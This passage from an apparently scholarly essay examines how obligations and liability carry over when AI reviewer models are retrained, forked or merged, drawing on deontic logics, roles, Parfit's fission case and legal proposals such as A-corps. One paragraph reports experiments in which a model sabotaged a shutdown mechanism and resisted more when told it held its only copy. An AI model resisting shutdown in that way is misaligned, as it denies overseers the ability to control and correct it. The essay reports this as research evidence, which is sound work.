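3. a = b.
4. Substituting a for b in line 2, a ought that not-p.
5. By the optional axiom that obligations are consistent, an agent that ought that p is not also obliged that not-p. So by line 1, it is false that a ought that not-p, which contradicts line 4.

Some logicians would give up the consistency axiom because they think real obligations can conflict. That removes the contradiction, but there is still no world in which agent a has met all its obligations, so everything becomes obligatory for a.

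Merging can also make compatible obligations conflict. Suppose the reviewers had adopted the plan "a approves, b and c block", which holds back a faulty release. All three can do their parts, but if a = b, substitution implies that a ought to approve and that a ought to block.

The error is in line 3, because identity cannot begin at a particular time. If a = b is true, a and b were always the same agent, so if a blocked last month's release and b approved it, one agent did both. The axiom about distinct agents has an equally strange result. Because a and b are distinct, it is obligatory for every engineer that they be distinct, so no engineer is ever permitted to make a = b true. Yet an engineer merged the models on Wednesday, and the company's rules may well have allowed it. Merging therefore produces a new agent rather than revealing that two names belonged to one agent.

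To describe the event, we can add times to the names. The reviewers a_Mon and b_Mon and the merged model m_Fri are three different agents, and a separate relation records that m_Fri succeeds the other two. Reviewer c, which nobody changed, succeeds itself. We then need a rule of inheritance. The simplest is

if x has an unfulfilled obligation that p, and y succeeds x, then y has an obligation that p.

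Under this rule, retraining passes a's duty to a′, and forking passes it to each successor. Merging gives m_Fri an obligation that p and another that not-p, so the contradiction returns even though nobody has asserted a false identity. The names must include times, but the rule must also specify what happens when inherited duties conflict.

The company could rank the two contracts and let m inherit only the higher-ranked duty. It could also refuse to merge the models until it has settled the conflict with the customers. A third option is to use Frijters's directed obligations, which an agent owes to someone in particular. His consistency axiom for these applies to each pair of agents separately, so m can have an obligation to k that the release is held back and an obligation to l that it ships. This works only if we reject his optional axiom that whatever an agent owes to someone is also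 a general obligation of that agent. Whatever m does, it will wrong one of the customers, but the logic stays consistent and the company can see whom it has to compensate.

Merging models can usefully be compared with delegation, which an abstract among Olga Pacheco's papers at the research institute INESC TEC describes as a transfer of obligations or permissions from one agent to another. Whoever delegates a task decides what to pass on. In a merger, neither model delegates anything, so the company has to decide which obligations and permissions pass to the merged model.

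### Agents that can disappear and names that can move

Several logics relax the assumption of fixed identity. Most concern knowledge or change over time rather than obligation, but we can borrow their techniques.

One approach is to let the set of agents vary. Yang (2025), in *Impure Simplicial Complex and Term-Modal Logic with Assignment Operators*, studies what agents know about each other when some of them may be dead. In one earlier logic, a dead agent counts as knowing everything, including contradictions. Yang prevents this by allowing names only in two operators, "if a is alive, then ..." and "a is alive and ...", so any formula that attributes knowledge to a must first address whether a is alive.

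Applied to obligations, this makes "if a is running, a ought to order the audit" true on Friday, after the retraining, but only because a is not running. "If a is running, a ought not to order the audit" is true for the same reason. The company should therefore record outstanding duties in the form "a is running and ought to ...", which is false on Friday. Unlike Frijters's logic, this one can express that a bearer has gone, but nothing in it connects a with a′, a₁ or m, so a's duties vanish in all three changes. Yang also draws the agents of every world from one finite list, so the company would have to list every possible successor in advance.

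Another approach lets names move from one agent to another. Grove (1995), in *Naming and identity in epistemic logic part II*, observed that logics for many agents sometimes do not distinguish the agents from the names they use for each other. The name "the first reviewer" might refer to a on Monday and a′ on Friday, which gives "On Friday, the first reviewer ought to have ordered the audit" two readings. The logic in Wang and Seligman's *When Names Are Not Commonly Known* (2018) can separate such readings with an operator that stores a name's current holder in a variable. The duty stays with a, the old weights, if we store the holder on Monday, but falls on a′ if we look up the name on Friday.

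Movable names therefore suit retraining. They also describe merging better, since "the first reviewer is the second reviewer" can be false on Monday and true on Friday without changing last month's votes. But if we look up both names on Friday, m has both reviewers' duties, and the conflict remains. After a fork, a name that must pick out one agent has two candidates. Naumov and Zhang (2025) use names that depend on an agent as well as a world, such as "boss" and "buddy". "Successor" could work this way, but it too would have to pick out more than one agent after a fork.

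### Groups given by description

Grove and Halpern developed a logic in which a name can refer to any number of agents. Bílková, Christoff and Roy (2021), in *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names*, restate it with a function that assigns each name a possibly empty set of agents at each world. The logic has "everyone named n knows" and "someone named n knows" in place of "agent a knows".

If agent a is forked into a₁ and a₂, the name n, meaning "successor of a", applies to both. The phrases "everyone named n knows" and "someone named n knows" can be adapted to obligations by replacing "knows" with "ought to". "Everyone named n ought to order an audit" then gives the duty to each fork, while "someone named n ought to order an audit" gives it to at least one of them. Neither sentence expresses a duty that the forks hold jointly, which requires a group operator.

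A claim about every member of a group is true if the group is empty. In an example from Bílková and colleagues, a world contains no internet trolls, so every troll there knows that Donald Trump was impeached and every troll also knows that he was not. Similarly, if the company deletes *a* without replacing it, "every successor of *a* ought to order an audit" is true although nobody has the duty. The company should therefore also require that *a* has at least one successor.

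Bílková and colleagues prove that this logic cannot express "agent a knows", because it cannot distinguish between agents with the same name. If a₁ orders an audit and a₂ does not, the corresponding logic of obligation could express that some successor failed, but not which one.

The same idea applies to the reviewers as a team. Bílková and Sedlár (2023), in *Epistemic Logics of Structured Intensional Groups*, point out that if a group is just a set of agents, a change of members produces a different group. They define a group by a property that different agents can have in different worlds. "The reviewers" can then remain one group through all three changes, although what the group ought to do may change. Suppose each agent has one vote and the company still ships any release with two approvals:

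| Change | Reviewers on Friday | Blocks needed to hold the release back |
|---|---|---|
| none | a, b, c | at least 2 |
| a retrained | a′, b, c | at least 2 |
| a forked | a₁, a₂, b, c | at least 3 |
| a and b merged | m, c | at least 1 |

The group ought to hold a faulty release back in every row, but after a change it may need a new plan to do so, even if it keeps its name. Before the fork, if a, b and c had agreed that b and c would block the release, it would have stayed back whatever a did. After the fork, a₁ and a₂ can ship it with their two votes.

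A group description can accommodate retraining, forking and merging only if the group's membership can vary. *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups* (2022) describes groups by a property, such as being a doctor, which avoids long lists of names. But it treats membership as rigid, with no uncertainty about who belongs, so it does not help with successor models.

### Counterparts instead of identity

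Counterpart relations deal with the changes more directly. Instead of asking whether an agent on Friday is identical to one on Monday, we record which agents on Friday are its counterparts:

| Change | Counterpart pairs |
|---|---|
| retraining | (a, a′) |
| forking | (a, a₁), (a, a₂) |
| merging | (a, m), (b, m) |

Computer scientists use such relations to reason about systems whose parts change as they run. *A Presheaf Semantics for Quantified Temporal Logics* (2021) defines counterpart models in which each step from one state to the next comes with a partial function from the elements of the old state to those of the new. An element with no value disappears, and two elements with the same value merge. An element of the new state that is not the value of any old element is newly created. Because a function gives each element at most one value, this version cannot represent a fork as two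 counterparts of one agent. A relation can, and *Specification and verification of a linear-time logic for graph transformation* (2023) includes duplication along with destruction, creation and merging.

Counterparts are therefore the best of these devices for recording what happened to the models. They make the relation "y succeeds x" precise, and the company can use its training records to identify which models it relates. However, these logics describe change and have no obligation operator, so they do not determine whether a duty passes to all counterparts or only one, or which duty m should keep if the duties of a and b conflict.

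### Duties attached to a role

Companies already have a way to keep duties in place while people come and go, which is to attach them to a position. Carmo, partly in joint work with Pacheco, defines the obligation of a role r as follows:

role r has an obligation that p if and only if every agent that holds r ought, acting in r, to bring it about that p.

In Carmo's logic, a role is not an agent and does not act. Its duties always fall on whoever holds it, because Carmo thinks someone must be open to punishment if nobody fulfils them. The logic also distinguishes an agent's acts in one role from its acts in another, since a president can do the same thing privately or as president.

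If the duty to order the audit belongs to the role of first reviewer, a has it until the retraining on Wednesday and a′ has it afterwards. After a fork, each successor that holds the role has the duty, so if the company wants a single audit, it should give the role to only one of them.

Roles help most with merging. Suppose m takes over the roles of first and second reviewer, and the company still counts one vote for each role. Under the plan "a approves, b and c block", m ought to approve as first reviewer and block as second reviewer. It can do both because it has two votes. If it had only one, it could not, and the company would have to change the plan. The company could also use Carmo's framework to declare the two roles incompatible, which would forbid one model from holding both.

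Attaching a duty to a role doesn't determine which agent violated the duty. Suppose a was supposed to order the audit by Tuesday and did not, and a′ now holds the role. The failure was a's, not a′'s. Carmo acknowledges that his framework offers no way to reason about time, and suggests combining it with dynamic logic. The company can deal with this by recording who held each role and when, then checking who held the relevant role at the deadline.

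Frijters and Pascucci (2024), in *Formalizing Decisional and Operational Roles in Legal Contracts via Term-Modal Logic*, add roles to a logic with named bearers. Their obligation operator lists the parties who made an agreement separately from those who must carry it out. In their example, a student named Anna agrees with a housing company that her professor will pay a €200 deposit into the company's account at a bank. Anna and the housing company are the parties to the agreement, while the professor and the bank have roles in carrying it out.

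This separation helps with retraining, because the company's agreement with a customer stays the same when a′ replaces a as the agent that must perform it. But the names are still rigid and the set of agents is constant. Replacing a with a′ gives a new instance of the same type of contract, and the logic does not imply that the old duty continues. The basic system also has no consistency axiom, so m can be obliged that p and obliged that not-p without contradiction. Unlike in Frijters's earlier logic, this conflict does not make everything obligatory, but the system does not determine which duty m should fulfil.

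### What fission implies about inheritance

All these logics leave the choice of an inheritance rule to us. Derek Parfit's work on personal identity gives a reason to reject, for forks, the rule that only a can have a's duties and that they therefore end when a does. He imagined that surgeons transplant the two halves of a person's brain into two bodies, and that both resulting people remember the original life. They cannot both be identical to the original person, since they would then be identical to each other, and choosing one would be arbitrary. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival does not depend on identity.

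If he is right, a's duties have not necessarily ended just because neither fork is identical to a. It would be odd if a duty that would survive with one good successor ended because there were two. The company could then cancel any inconvenient duty by making another copy.

Parfit's argument leaves open whether the duty falls on each fork, on one, or on both jointly. The answer depends on what the duty requires. If a had to keep a customer's data secret, each fork must keep it secret, because either could reveal it. If a had to order one audit, giving the same duty to each fork would produce two audits, so the company should assign the duty to one of them.

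Parfit thought that a commitment may lose force if the person who made it is only weakly connected psychologically to the later person, which makes the rule for retraining less certain. By analogy, extensive retraining might weaken a′'s duty to do what a agreed to do. This argument has some merit for blame, since it seems unfair to fault a′ for a careless vote by weights it hardly resembles. It is much less convincing for a duty still outstanding. The customer who expects an audit has the same claim however much the weights have changed, and the company should not be able to weaken that claim by training the model for longer.

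## Run, model, role or company: choosing who bears the obligation

If retraining a model cannot weaken a customer's claim to an audit, the duty to provide the audit must fall on something that outlasts the old weights. Logics of group obligation do not specify what should bear the duty, because anything with a set of available actions can count as an agent. In an AI system, the candidates include a single instance, a set of weights, a role such as "first reviewer", a deployment (everything one operator runs together as a system), and the company or person behind it.

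Suppose, in the constructed example, that the software company runs all three reviewers as one deployment. Reviewers a and b use the same weights, from a developer called Larch. Reviewer c uses weights from another developer, Maple. The reviewers' output is partly random, so a and b can vote differently.

### Four questions for each candidate

| Unit | Does it last until someone finds the breach? | Can records identify it? | Could it have acted otherwise? | Can it answer, pay or change? |
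|---|---|---|---|---|
| instance | often not | yes, if the log identifies each instance | yes, if it could have voted differently on its input | it can answer questions only while it runs, and it cannot pay |
| weights | usually, as a file | yes, if the log records the version | only through its instances | the developer can retrain them, but they cannot pay |
| role | yes | yes, if the company records who held it and when | only through its holder | the company can reassign it, but it cannot pay |
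| deployment | until the operator changes or closes it | yes, from its settings | yes, through any combination of votes | the operator can change it, but it can pay only if it has its own assets |
| company or person | usually | yes, if records connect it to the deployment | yes | yes, unless it is insolvent |

Assigning the obligation to the instance makes a vote easiest to trace but is the least useful choice for compensating anyone. Retraining the Larch weights could correct both a and b, but withdrawing the weights would also affect every other customer that uses them. A duty assigned to a role continues when the role's holder changes, but someone still has to fill the role. Normally only the company or person can pay, and even then a record must connect that company or person to the reviewers.

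### How the responsible set changes

The choice of unit also affects who counts as responsible. For three ways the faulty release can ship, the next table shows the contributors, those who belong to at least one minimal group. The last column shows who could have prevented the release whatever the others did.

| Unit | All three approve | Only a and b approve | Only a and c approve | Could have prevented it alone |
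|---|---|---|---|---|
| instance, or role with one vote | a, b, c | a, b | a, c | nobody |
| weights | Larch | Larch | Larch, Maple | Larch |
| deployment | the deployment | the deployment | the deployment | the deployment |
| company that runs it | the company | the company | the company | the company |

If the unit is a set of weights, Larch has two votes and Maple has one. When all three reviewers approve, Larch's two approvals are enough for release, so Maple does not contribute, although c was as careless as a and b. When only a and c approve, Larch's votes are split and Maple's approval is necessary. In both cases, only Larch could have prevented the release alone, by blocking twice.

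Maple still breaks an obligation when c approves. Blocking dominates approving because it gives a better result if a and b split their votes, and never a worse one. This obligation disappeared when a and b could never disagree, but here they can. If the company uses weights as its unit, it should therefore check for broken obligations as well as contributions.

Treating the whole deployment as one agent closes the responsibility gap, since the deployment could have blocked the release, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which reviewer to fix. It also matters who chooses the unit, because after three approvals Maple would prefer to count weights and Larch would prefer to count instances.

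### Counting AI agents by their goals

Lawyers face the same problem. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish thin from thick identification. Thin identification connects an AI system's action to a human or company that a court can hold liable. Thick identification divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties can influence those units directly.

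Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both, because people who deploy AI agents cannot predict or monitor every decision. They compare the situation to a Walmart employee who commits murder. If only Walmart were liable, the person best placed to prevent the killing would face no penalty.

They use twins, Anna and Betty, to show why goals matter. Nobody can tell the two apart, and Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. But if both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will readily confess to Betty's wrongdoing. The law then has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

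By this test, sharing weights does not make a and b one agent. Their prompts may give them different goals, while a and c may share a goal despite using different weights. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt described the computer as hosting their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But it is weak evidence about where one agent ends and another begins, because changing a prompt can affect a model in many ways.

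Instead of counting agents directly, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. The proposal has five parts:

1. The owners register the A-corp and disclose their identities.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key, which it uses to sign the A-corp's actions.
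3. The manager gives other agents tokens with limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100.
4. After an incident, investigators follow the signatures back to the A-corp and its owners.
5. Courts can take the A-corp's money and computing resources, which its agents need to achieve their goals.

The last part is meant to solve thick identification. A manager that could lose these resources has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. An A-corp that chooses its agents badly will eventually run out of resources and close.

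If a and b acted for one A-corp, both votes would be the A-corp's acts, and it would take Larch's place in the table of contributors. The A-corp could not avoid liability by arguing that b had exceeded its authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists this argument among the usual defences of a principal, the party for whom an agent acts, in ordinary agency law.

One objection is that penalties work on people because people have fears and desires. Arbel and colleagues reply that penalties can work on an AI agent as long as it changes its behaviour when a penalty would obstruct its goal. Another objection is that A-corps would give resources to agents that hide harmful aims. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can find and confiscate a registered company's resources more easily than resources an agent acquires secretly. Lynn LoPucki, whom they cite, argues that businesses run by algorithms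 should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime.

A more serious difficulty is that the manager has to recognise which agents share its goals, and Arbel and colleagues say that an agent's behaviour can be misleading about its goals. Competition may remove badly run A-corps, but only after they have caused harm, and an A-corp with no money cannot compensate anyone. Its owners would normally lose only what they had invested, although courts could make them pay personally if they had given the A-corp too little capital or used it to hide fraud.

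### Identifying AI agents in records

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose a more modest step, an identifier for each instance. They define an instance roughly as one user and one history of interaction, like a chat session. In the version they examine, the identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance. A log could then show that a and b use the same system and c does not. They also suggest what should happen when an instance or system changes:

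| Change | Identifier |
|---|---|
| a user reloads a saved session | stays the same |
| a session splits into two branches | each branch has its own, linked to the original |
| several instances form a larger system | the larger system has its own, linked to its parts |
| a user fine-tunes the system | the system part changes, with a link to the old one |

These links show the company which agents succeed which, but not which duties they inherit. They are also easy to avoid, since a user can break the link by copying the text of an old session into a new one. An attacker can use someone else's identifier, so Chan and colleagues warn against treating identifiers as conclusive evidence. People who run their own agents may have nobody to issue identifiers. A lasting identifier can also help others track its user.

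An identifier is of little use to a victim if it leads only to software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes cases in which investigators know which agent was at fault but cannot find the accountable principal. This can happen when several principals share an account, when one agent serves several principals and nobody records which one each task was for, or when the identity system does not connect agents to principals. The paper proposes giving each agent a permanent identifier connected to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour.

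*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese scheme that connects agents to verified people. A person verifies their identity once, then registers each agent's public key and accepts a digital credential. A sub-agent inherits the connection if it reaches its tools through the same server as its parent. The scheme solves thin identification, but the inherited connection alone would not show whether a or b had cast a particular vote. The paper also warns that platforms could exploit users' identities if every agent had to reveal them, so the scheme aims to keep users anonymous as well as accountable.

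### Dividing one loss among several parties

Even with perfect records, a court may have to divide a single loss. Under joint and several liability, each liable party is responsible for the whole amount. The victim can collect it from any of them, though not more than once, and a party that pays more than its share can usually claim the excess from the others. The law firm Kennedys notes in *The consequences of being even 1% liable* that defendants in the United States often wrongly expect to owe only their own percentage.

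Suppose a faulty release costs a customer $1 million. A court finds the software company 60% responsible, Larch 30% and Maple 10%, but the company is insolvent.

| Rule | Larch owes | Maple owes | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| several liability | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| joint and several liability | up to $1 million | up to $1 million | $1 million |
| joint and several, with reallocation | $750,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |

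Reallocation divides the insolvent company's $600,000 between Larch and Maple in the ratio of their shares, 3 to 1. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sets out these three rules and two hybrids for harm that cannot be divided. Under one hybrid, a party's liability depends on whether its share reaches a threshold, and under the other it depends on the type of damages. According to UBC Wiki's *Torts/Apportionment of liability*, Australia has proportionate liability by statute, so each party owes only its own part.

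*Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* gives three reasons for making several wrongdoers jointly liable, two of which are relevant here. The rule moves the risk of one party's insolvency from the victim to the other wrongdoers. It also deters wrongdoing when the harm is indivisible, which the paper calls perhaps the classic reason. The rule can seem harsh on Maple, but it separates the question of what the defendants owe each other from the question of who bears the loss when one cannot pay. A single numerical share would combine the two. Shapley shares, for instance, could determine what the defendants owe each other without making the customer bear an insolvent defendant's share.

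Sometimes the victim does not need to prove fault. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. If a defect in the release injured a consumer, the software company would be liable as the manufacturer, and the consumer would not have to find out which reviewer had been careless.

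The directive also makes some changes to a model less important for liability. A product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that if someone else substantially alters the product outside that control and puts it on the market, liability for the alteration moves to them. But only natural persons can claim compensation, and the directive excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A business customer that lost $1 million would need another legal basis, such as its contract.

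California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk that a system will evade human control. Arbel and colleagues object that it does not specify how to attribute the evasion when the system has millions of instances. Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would create companies run entirely by AI agents. Each would carry the word "Automatizada" in its name and be liable, up to the value of its assets, for harm its agents caused. Arbel and colleagues point out in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), that victims would still have to find out which company's agents had harmed them. The bill was still a proposal in late September, according to iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados* (2026).

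### Can an AI system have obligations?

Under current law, the reviewers have no legal duties. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, explains that the law imposes duties on persons, so telling an AI agent to follow the law is like telling a cow to follow it. One response is to create a category of "legal actors", which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes as having duties without being legal persons. Such agents would refuse to break the law even if their principals told them to.

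Others would assign duties only to people. Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote, thinks the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings. Ryan Calo warned that treating robots as if they had intentions has little benefit and may do much harm. Talk of a reviewer's duty can hide human responsibility. For example, a report that "reviewers a and b failed" draws attention away from whoever deployed two copies of one model as separate checks.

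In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) treat AI systems as non-personal agents whose conduct the law can attribute to identifiable human principals. They can then describe what AI systems do without making them responsible in place of people. The law firm Jones Walker summarises their distinction as one between status (whether something is a legal person) and attribution (how the law assigns intent and responsibility). The software company could therefore be responsible for b's approval without anyone deciding that b is a person.

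Another reply is that the reviewers' obligations do not replace the company's. In the theory of group obligations, the trio and its members can all fail to meet their obligations at once, and one failure does not cancel another. The company could have a duty to choose independent reviewers even if a and b each have a duty to block.

The worry about hidden responsibility is more convincing when a legal form limits what people must pay. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration, disclosure of owners and revocable credentials would make AI agents easier to control. That answers the concern about anonymity, but the people behind an A-corp with few assets might still avoid paying for most of the harm it caused. The company can test a against the standard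 "a ought to block" without accepting such an arrangement.

### Adding people to the set of agents

If all three reviewers approve simultaneously, none of them could have prevented the release by acting alone. Adding a person or another company closes this responsibility gap only if the new agent had enough power to prevent the release.

| Agents added to the reviewers | Who could have prevented the release alone | Result |
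|---|---|---|
| none | nobody | gap |
| a human with a fourth vote, while two approvals remain enough | nobody | gap |
| an operator who can stop any release | the operator | one responsible agent |
| the operator, and Larch if it could have supplied weights that always catch this fault | the operator, and also Larch | diffusion |

The human with a fourth vote has no more power than the other reviewers. The operator's veto closes the responsibility gap, but there is then diffusion of responsibility because Larch can supply better weights. Adding Maple would not change the last result, because a and b could still ship the release if c caught the fault.

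Larch's choice must come before the vote. If both happened at once, Larch could ensure that a blocks while a could still approve, which would violate the independence of agents. Under Naumov and Tao's stricter definition, Larch would count as responsible only if it knew which weights would catch the fault. The operator, by contrast, knew that stopping the release would prevent it from shipping.

The power to prevent a mistake is not enough to justify blaming the added people. Someone could nearly always have prevented an AI system's mistake by not building the system or not using it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* assigns end users the final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain of services. Under the counterfactual test, an operator who never stopped a release would be responsible for every faulty one, including those that no reasonable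 check would have caught.

To blame the operator, the company must also identify an obligation the operator failed to meet. Suppose the release policy required an engineer to test any release whose only two approvals came from a and b. An operator who skipped the test has little excuse if an hour's testing would have found the fault. But if the only way to prevent the fault was to stop every release, Friedenberg and Halpern's measure would assign much less blame, because stopping every release is so costly.

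The operator's veto must also be usable in practice. An operator who has ten seconds to consider each release can press the stop button but cannot check whether the release is faulty. The company should therefore record whether the operator had a veto and how much time and information the operator had.
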